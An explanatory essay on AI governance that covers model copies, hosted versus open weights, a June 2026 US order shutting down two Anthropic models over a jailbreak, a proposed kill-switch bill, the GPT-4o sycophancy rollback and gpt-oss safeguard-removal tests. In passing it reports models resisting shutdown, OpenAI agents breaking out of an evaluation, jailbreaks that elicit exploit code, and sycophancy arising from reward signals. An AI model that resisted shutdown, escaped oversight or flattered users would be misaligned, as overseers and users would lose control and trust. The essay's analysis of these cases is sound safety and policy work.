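# Can AI Be Regulated or Aligned as a Single Entity? Central Developers, Separate Deployments and What Follows for Governance

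## The question: one system or many separate ones

AI governance is the work of deciding what artificial-intelligence systems may do, who is responsible for them, and how governments or companies enforce those decisions. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They use this ability to answer questions, write software and, when connected to other programs, take actions. Regulation tries to keep these systems safe by placing duties on companies and people, while alignment means changing the model itself so that its behaviour and aims match what its developers, users or society intend. Both seem to need a definite thing that a regulator can inspect or an engineer can correct, and a common objection is that no such thing exists.

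The strongest form of the objection is that there is no AI to govern, only many programs that many people run for their own purposes. A rule broad enough to cover them all would catch harmless software, while one that spared such software would miss most of the danger. An engineer who corrects one program leaves the others unchanged. Anyone can also copy the file that holds a capable model, so whoever wants it will have it, and a ban would fail as drug prohibition did. Stout (2026) gives the current version of this copying argument in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, describing such files as "weightless, infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost" and saying that people around the world already hold them.

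Three separate claims bear on this question: "AI" is not one technology, one model is not one agent, and no single party controls every use. All three are largely true, but they have quite different consequences, and the first two are much less of an obstacle to governance than people who cite them tend to think.

### "AI" is not one technology

While the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, an essay on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market argued that "AI" is a label for assorted software tools that use different methods for different ends. It objected that the draft law defined the term so loosely that it might cover office programs and spam filters, and proposed legislating against harms instead. Labour law, for example, should deal with biased hiring whether the bias came from an algorithm or an Excel spreadsheet. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum,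 2025) calls the heterogeneity of AI a core challenge for regulators, and argues that general-purpose models make it worse because even a single model performs many functions for its users.

This is a good argument against a bad definition, but a legislature worried about large language models can define them by cost, size or capability and leave spam filters alone. The harm-by-harm approach also has a weakness. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before Canada's parliament said that nobody can count the uses people will find for ChatGPT, which might be health care today and space exploration tomorrow, so a regulator who chases each application separately is playing whac-a-mole. The witness added that some risks, at least among the more extreme ones, come irreducibly from the model. The variety of uses is then a reason to regulate the model they share.

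The variety of deployments limits what anyone can learn by examining the shared model in advance. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that a test certifying a model before release would have to anticipate every tool and context the model might encounter, including tools not yet invented. It proposed continuous evaluation in real use instead, which works only if someone can observe that use.

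### One model is not one agent

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, a student uses the same model to revise for an exam, and a fraudster uses it to write letters that seem to come from a bank. All three depend on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

They share very little else. Each conversation is a separate run, meaning one execution of the model with its own context, so the patients' notes do not appear in the student's conversation unless somebody connects the two. Each party also has its own deployment, which is the model as that party sets it up, with its own instructions, tools, data and permissions. For example, the hospital's deployment can open medical records, while the fraudster's has a list of addresses.

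Philosophers disagree about which of these things, if any, counts as an individual. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. Hardware is a poor candidate because a provider may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip serves many users at once. The model as a whole is also a poor candidate because its behaviour varies so much with context that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

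Beckmann and Butlin defend a closely related view with an argument based on how models generate text. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), a model draws on stored results from every earlier position in the same conversation. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than frontier systems, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier positions. No such links connect the hospital's run to the student's.

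But separate runs share a default character, which developers train into the weights. Beckmann and Butlin discuss experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and produced a broadly malign persona that appeared in contexts unrelated to code. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost (sometimes a few hundred dollars). It is alarming that a small change can spread so far, but the finding also answers the objection. Changing the weights changes every later run that uses them, so alignment does not have to proceed one conversation at a time.

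How AIs are counted still matters to lawyers. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to some human, from "thick" identification, which picks out AI agents by their goals. They ask whether the developer Anthropic, when it aligns its model Claude, is aligning the base model, each fine-tuned deployment, or each conversation. They want both kinds of identification because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, and penalizing the wrong agent has no deterrent effect.

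Whether different runs pursue a common interest is an open empirical question. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told in their instructions that the machine held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This is weak evidence, since a model might just be reacting to a more dramatic prompt. In ordinary cases the thin kind of identification is enough. A court that wants to punish the fraudster has to trace the letters to a person, but it doesn't have to decide how many agents wrote them.

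### No single party controls every deployment

The claim about control is the serious one, and how far it holds depends on where the weights are.

A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls or contracts for. The hospital, the student and the fraudster send text to the model and receive text back. The developer can see all of this text, subject to any privacy terms it has agreed to, along with account and usage data. Stout lists account creation, payment signals and query patterns, which the provider sees long before any regulator could. The developer can change the model's behaviour by retraining the weights or by adjusting the safeguards around them, such as filters and account monitoring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also lists revoking access and shutting the model down completely among a closed developer's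 powers. The developer can therefore close the fraudster's account and leave the other two alone, or cut off all three.

A developer that can see misuse may not recognise it. Stout recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. A fraudster who uses a model to write plausible letters in small batches may go unnoticed for a long time.

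Now suppose the developer publishes the weights, making this an open-weight model, and all three download them. The hospital runs the model on its own servers, the student on a good laptop, and the fraudster on a rented machine. The developer sees none of this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial substitutes for direct monitoring: watermarks in the output, fingerprints that link a modified model to its source, and inference from abuse of comparable hosted systems. These can reveal classes of misuse, but they will not show the developer what this particular fraudster is doing.

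Each holder can now change the model's behaviour, while the developer can only offer changes. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the hospital will probably install it, but the fraudster has good reason not to. He can also remove the original safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who holds a model can trivially disable external filters, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove safeguards. It concludes that enough data and training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome.

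Each of the three can switch off only its own copy, so nobody can switch off all of them. Repositories can delete the file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this significantly hinders casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere.

The hospital benefits from this arrangement because its records can stay in the building and no company can withdraw the system overnight. The firm that rents the fraudster his machine can still cut him off, and the police can still arrest him. But there is no longer a single party that could act on all three at once.

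### From the chip to the user

Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that open weights "unbundle" control. With a hosted model, one company typically holds the weights, decides who gets access and chooses when to update. With open weights, one organisation trains the model, a repository distributes it, another team fine-tunes it, and a product builder connects it to data and tools. Each had a different chance to prevent a given harm, and Buytaert thinks each should answer for that chance. Casper and colleagues add that these chains often cross national borders, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable.

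The number of parties differs enormously from stage to stage. The hardware figures below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip ownership, though its data do not cover every chip. The figure for modified models comes from a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.

| Stage | What a party there controls | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who gets the hardware | Five firms supply the chips that Epoch AI counts |
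| Owner of computing capacity | Who may use the machines | Five companies own 71% of it (end of 2025) |
| Developer | Training, testing, release | A small group near the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| Modifier | Fine-tuning, including the removal of safeguards | Over 151,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone |
| Host | Service to others, logs, refusals | A few large cloud firms, plus anyone with suitable machines |
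| Deployer | Instructions, data, tools, permissions | No reliable count |
| User | Requests, and what happens to the answers | Many millions |

The number of parties involved rises sharply at the stage where people modify models. Hugging Face (2026), whose site is the main public repository for models, reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026, people added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. These figures overstate the number of independent modifiers, because one account can post thousands of derivatives and many are only compressed versions of the original. Even if the true number is much lower, no agency could license every modifier.

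A control point is a stage with few enough parties for a government to supervise. Chip makers, large developers and the biggest cloud hosts are control points, but people disagree about whether the law should use them. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours entity-based rules, which apply to companies with certain features, over rules based on the model or its use. By contrast, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argued that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will create any. Stout is sceptical about restricting weights but still recommends a control point, since he wants firms that sell access to models to police that access.

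### Why the number of uncontrolled copies matters

How much a gap in control matters depends on the kind of harm. Cumulative harm grows with the number of users. The bank letters are an example, as are the social effects of AI that Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* compares to those of smartphones. If phones did damage teenagers' mental health, the damage came from their general spread rather than any single product launch. Single-actor harm is severe harm that one user or one copy can cause alone, such as help with a weapon that kills many people. In July 2026, Buytaert wrote that he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made harm on that scale much easier, but he thought one eventually would.

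In a hypothetical case, a million people run a model, and a new rule brings 95% of them under effective supervision, leaving 50,000 outside it. If the harm is cumulative and every user contributes equally, the rule has removed 95% of the harm, a reduction few laws achieve.

Suppose instead that each unsupervised user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If *n* of them act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. With a million users, a catastrophe is almost certain, and with 50,000 the chance is still above 99%. To get it below 1%, the rule could leave no more than 100 users unsupervised. The rule is still worth having because it cuts the expected number of catastrophes from 100 to 5, but it doesn't make a catastrophe unlikely, which is what people wanted from it.

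Differences among real users sharpen this contrast. Obstacles mostly stop casual users, who probably account for a good deal of cumulative harm. The determined minority who get round them are the people to fear when one person is enough to cause the harm. Stout argues that cheap open models may be the only economical way to put phishing detection on billions of devices, which would reduce the damage each fraudster does. Such a defence helps against many small attacks, but less against one that does its damage before anybody can respond.

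A copy here means a set of weights, and whoever holds one can start as many runs as their hardware allows. Whether a particular AI system can be governed "as a single entity" therefore depends on three questions of fact: who can change or stop the system, how many such parties there are, and what one copy outside their reach could do.

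## One order, a worldwide shutdown: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because both versions were the same model, only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability.

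At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent it to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that it required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models kept running, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

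The letter gave no specific reason, but officials soon did. One told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or prompted it in a way that got round its safeguards. The official added that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the claim to a report by Amazon researchers, who had tested Fable rather than Mythos. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

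The government reversed the directive in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

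Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a voluntary industry standard. It presented these commitments partly as a continuation of existing work, so it is hard to tell which of them, if any, secured the reversal.

### Why one letter was enough

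Fable and Mythos were hosted models. Some customers reached Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, but Anthropic could withdraw it there too. The government could therefore send its order to one company, which was within its jurisdiction and had a great deal to lose. It did not have to find any users, and no user had a copy that would keep working. A model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable in an evening, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is nothing to switch off.

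Anthropic could stop everyone at once, but not only the people the order named. The order took effect immediately, and the company said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider can use a network address or payment card to guess a customer's location, but location does not establish nationality. A French engineer living in Ohio looks much like her American neighbours, and the hospital in the earlier example might have one account and staff from thirty countries. Anthropic also cannot reliably tell customers' nationality from their requests, although it can identify a fraudster that way.

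This limit came from gaps in what the company knew about its customers, and better records could have eased it. Selected organisations got Mythos back early because there were few of them and the government could approve them by name. Doing the same for Fable would have required checking the identities of an enormous number of people and intruding on their privacy. A government that wants to give narrower orders needs companies to collect that information before an emergency.

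### Was the jailbreak serious?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. As Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that the export control was a last resort.

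The officials' concern had more merit than Anthropic's defenders allowed. The company had argued that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, then released a version of the new one to the public with strict safeguards. Officials who saw those safeguards fail once had some reason to wonder how else they might fail. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought Anthropic had invited the government to treat its product as a munition by repeatedly describing it as one.

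Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its faults, which is routine work for people who defend software. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities when the company tested them. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over one narrow failure would halt new releases across the industry.

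Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The settlement also fits Anthropic's account better than the government's, since Commerce lifted the control after a fix aimed at one technique, while Anthropic still said openly that others would be found.

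If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did very little to reduce the danger that prompted it. The government had complete control over the two models but hardly any over the ability that worried it, because other models had that ability too. Someone looking for those particular flaws could have used another model the same evening, including one from a Chinese developer that had no reason to obey Lutnick's letter.

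Some observers suspected the government of acting on a grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon later declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control comparable models. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by 1 July the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That makes a grudge less likely to be the sole explanation, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

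### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government had a plausible legal basis, although it had not published one when he wrote on 15 June. The most likely basis is the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of sensitive goods and know-how. These rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without the usual public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

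It is less clear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Model weights fit the export rules best, but a control on weights would not apply to ordinary users of a hosted model. It would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, including people the company might need to repair the safeguards.

Commerce could instead argue that the dangerous answers are the export, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled tools. Whether that justifies cutting off all foreign users depends on how well Anthropic's filters work, which the two sides disagreed about. Finally, Commerce could argue that using the model from abroad is itself an export. Rozenshtein doubts this, since export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software running on American servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to such use.

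His larger complaint is that the government acted through a "standardless export letter" on contested facts. No statute specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government could withdraw a model worldwide, or who should check the evidence first. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The United States therefore combined voluntary testing with an emergency power that had no stated limits.

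In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statutory process, and Amodei had argued for something similar days before the letter arrived. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would create part of such a process. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine the most capable models before release, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. Reviewing a model before release is much less disruptive than recalling it, because no hospital depends on it yet.

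### What happened to demand

On 13 June, the day after the directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, promising businesses a system they could run on their own hardware in any country. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that all three announcements were responses to American policy.

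Graylin and Rosenwasser may be right about the advertising, but they offer no evidence that Lutnick's letter led Z.ai to change GLM-5.2's release date. The model must have been nearly finished before he wrote the letter, because nobody trains and prepares a large model overnight.

Their figures on use have a similar problem. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But the rise began about a year and a half before the shutdown, and low prices could explain much of it. If the order had an effect, usage would have jumped after 12 June, and a comparison between 2024 and 2026 cannot show that. OpenRouter's customers also already shop around among models, so their habits are weak evidence of what a bank or a ministry with a long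 contract would do.

The argument about trust is better, because a foreign business that lost its model overnight, through a decision it had no say in, now has a good reason to want one that nobody can withdraw. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post urging its customers to use open weights and "control their fate". Shutdowns work because people depend on hosted models, and each one gives some of those people a reason to stop depending on them. Rare shutdowns under published rules would probably drive fewer people away than letters sent without warning.

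### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July to establish the power in statute. The sponsors complained that Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law" in June (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). They also cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, although the draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack.

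The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. Read literally, the revenue test would not have covered Fable 5 in June, because a model released that month had earned nothing in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this when it revises the definitions, as the bill requires every year.

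Covered companies would have to be able to suspend particular accounts, cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down entirely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
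- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, he or she may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it must obey the order while the Secretary reconsiders. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

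The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems of June, but it might not have authorised the June order. The emergency power begins only after an incident, and nobody reported deaths or damage on the required scale. Lieu describes the power more broadly than the text does, as a response to a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The bill also excludes testing, which is how Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak. That exclusion might also cover the other example, because OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they broke out. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, says the bill leaves out the very events that prompted it. A court might disagree, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent loose on the internet has left one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without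 defining it.

CyberScoop mainly objects that a mandatory kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will find. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The comparison is weak for hosted models because the Clipper Chip gave the government direct access, whereas under this bill the government sends an order and the company carries it out. Anthropic could already turn its models off in June, though no law required it to build that capability.

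The danger to services that depend on the model is more serious. If banks and power grids come to rely on a few hosted models, a mistaken order or an intruder who gains access to a company's controls could stop many services at once. The bill tells Homeland Security to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and to consider requiring a fallback to a backup or an earlier version. That seems practical, since Anthropic already sends Opus 4.8 the requests that Fable blocks.

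Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the bill on different grounds in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, so any delay would probably come from the government. Because officials must first determine that an incident has happened, the bill is better suited to stopping a continuing danger than to preventing a sudden one.

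Lieu replies that the only choices now are doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world", whereas his bill would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. That is an improvement on the June shutdown when the problem is a suspicious account or a particular ability. It would not have helped Anthropic separate foreigners from Americans, because the bill does not require companies to identify their users. Lieu also compares the bill to crash testing for cars and says it would not slow model development.

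Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and that Lieu, newly elected to lead the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the old Congress ended. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

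As written, the bill does not cover published weights. A developer that only posts weights for download offers no hosted service, and a company that hosts someone else's open model would have to be able to stop only its own service. Homeland Security must consider how developers make weights available when it revises the definitions, so it might try to extend the law to cover them. But no rule could recall copies people already have. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reproduces an August interview in which Lieu called open weights a difficult problem and left open the possibility of including them later in an alert system. By then, officials in Washington were instead debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

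## Whether a developer's alignment work reaches every user: GPT-4o and gpt-oss, 2025

Developers change how a model behaves, by retraining it or rewriting its instructions, far more often than they shut one down, and the changes reach people who never asked for them. Two OpenAI releases in 2025 show how far this alignment work can reach. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. In August it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which it could not withdraw.

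### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that did them no good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful ideas, and Casper and colleagues say external evaluators found that it encouraged self-harm.

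The fault came from the last stage of training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then has it write its own answers and scores them with a set of reward signals. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked like an improvement when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, attributed the problem to too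 much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it without the company's training data and reward weights.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test before launch measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but sycophancy could also appear with ordinary users. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the expert testers' unease and released the update.

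The user trial was an especially weak check because it measured whether people liked the answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model to give answers that people liked. A model that flattered users would do well in both the training and the trial. A larger trial would have given a more precise result but would have been no better at revealing the flattery.

The update probably reached at least tens of millions of people, though nobody has published a count. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but the update was fully live for only about four days, and some of those people may have used other models. Willison (2025), a software developer's commentary, describes the updated model as a custom GPT-4o for ChatGPT, so businesses that built on another version may not have received it.

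OpenAI started the repair late on Sunday by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The company says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything or even know that something had gone wrong. Willison compared the company's second account of the incident to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

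Because control was central, one misjudgement about reward signals changed conversations all over the world, and the developer undid the change with a single decision. People running their own copies of an older model would have avoided the bad update, but they also would not have received any repair automatically.

Most of the harm from sycophancy builds up over time, so a repair that reaches every user is very valuable, though it doesn't help someone who acted on bad advice on the Saturday, before the repair.

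The repair was also quick partly because the fault was obvious. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. If a hosted model began to favour one political party very slightly, the change would reach just as many people and might go unnoticed for months. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, test for sycophancy, offer some users an early trial and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch. These measures were sensible but voluntary, and users still had to rely on OpenAI to carry them out.

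### Testing what others could make of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a licence that lets people use and modify them freely. The larger model fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller one can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company cannot add protections or revoke access once the weights are released.

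Casper and colleagues contrast this release with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could reverse. When they wrote, gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, though one person can download the same file repeatedly.

OpenAI had to look for serious dangers before release, and testing only the version it planned to publish would have missed some of them. The company had trained that version to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can remove such refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score revealed very little about its knowledge. After OpenAI altered the model, it scored higher than human experts.

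*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made and tested these altered versions. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

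OpenAI first assessed whether an altered model reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules about dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards making a known biological threat. OpenAI used its hosted model o3, which it had judged to be below High, as a reference point. It then assessed whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with open-weight models, comparing it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

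The altered model stayed below High in both fields. In biology, it answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to it.

The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The altered model still scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models without substantially advancing them.

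OpenAI also showed its methods to outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran its own tests, in which the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average. This result is somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's internal ones but still consistent with a model below the High threshold.

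These tests were a reasonable basis for releasing gpt-oss, and a much better one than counting how often the unaltered model refused. One weakness in them favours the decision. OpenAI gave the special training only to its own model and not to the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

Other weaknesses are more worrying. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might do better. The weights will also still be available when better ways of altering them exist, and OpenAI could not withdraw the model if a repeat of its 2025 test gave a different result.

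Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with comparing each release with earlier ones. Ten developers might each publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the last and truthfully say that their own release had made little difference, yet together they could push open models past a dangerous level. A comparison with existing models therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach that threshold if progress continued, so the gpt-oss results do not show that later releases, such as Kimi K3, are below it.

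### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because safety training usually leaves the underlying ability in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the view that such training is often just a "wrapper" around what a model can already do. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found that none kept its safeguards when someone tried to remove them.

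A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on a collection they had filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

The filter first searched each document for words from a list. The stricter version of the experiment removed any document with at least two of those words, about 8% of the main collection. In a gentler version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents during the final part of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

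The researchers tested for "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in themselves. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. On subjects unrelated to biology, they did as well as the unfiltered models.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training (each step is one adjustment to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

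Filtering also held up better under ordinary further training. The researchers compared it with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological threats, but the filtered models showed no such loss. A hospital that trained its copy on its own records might thus remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to or noticing.

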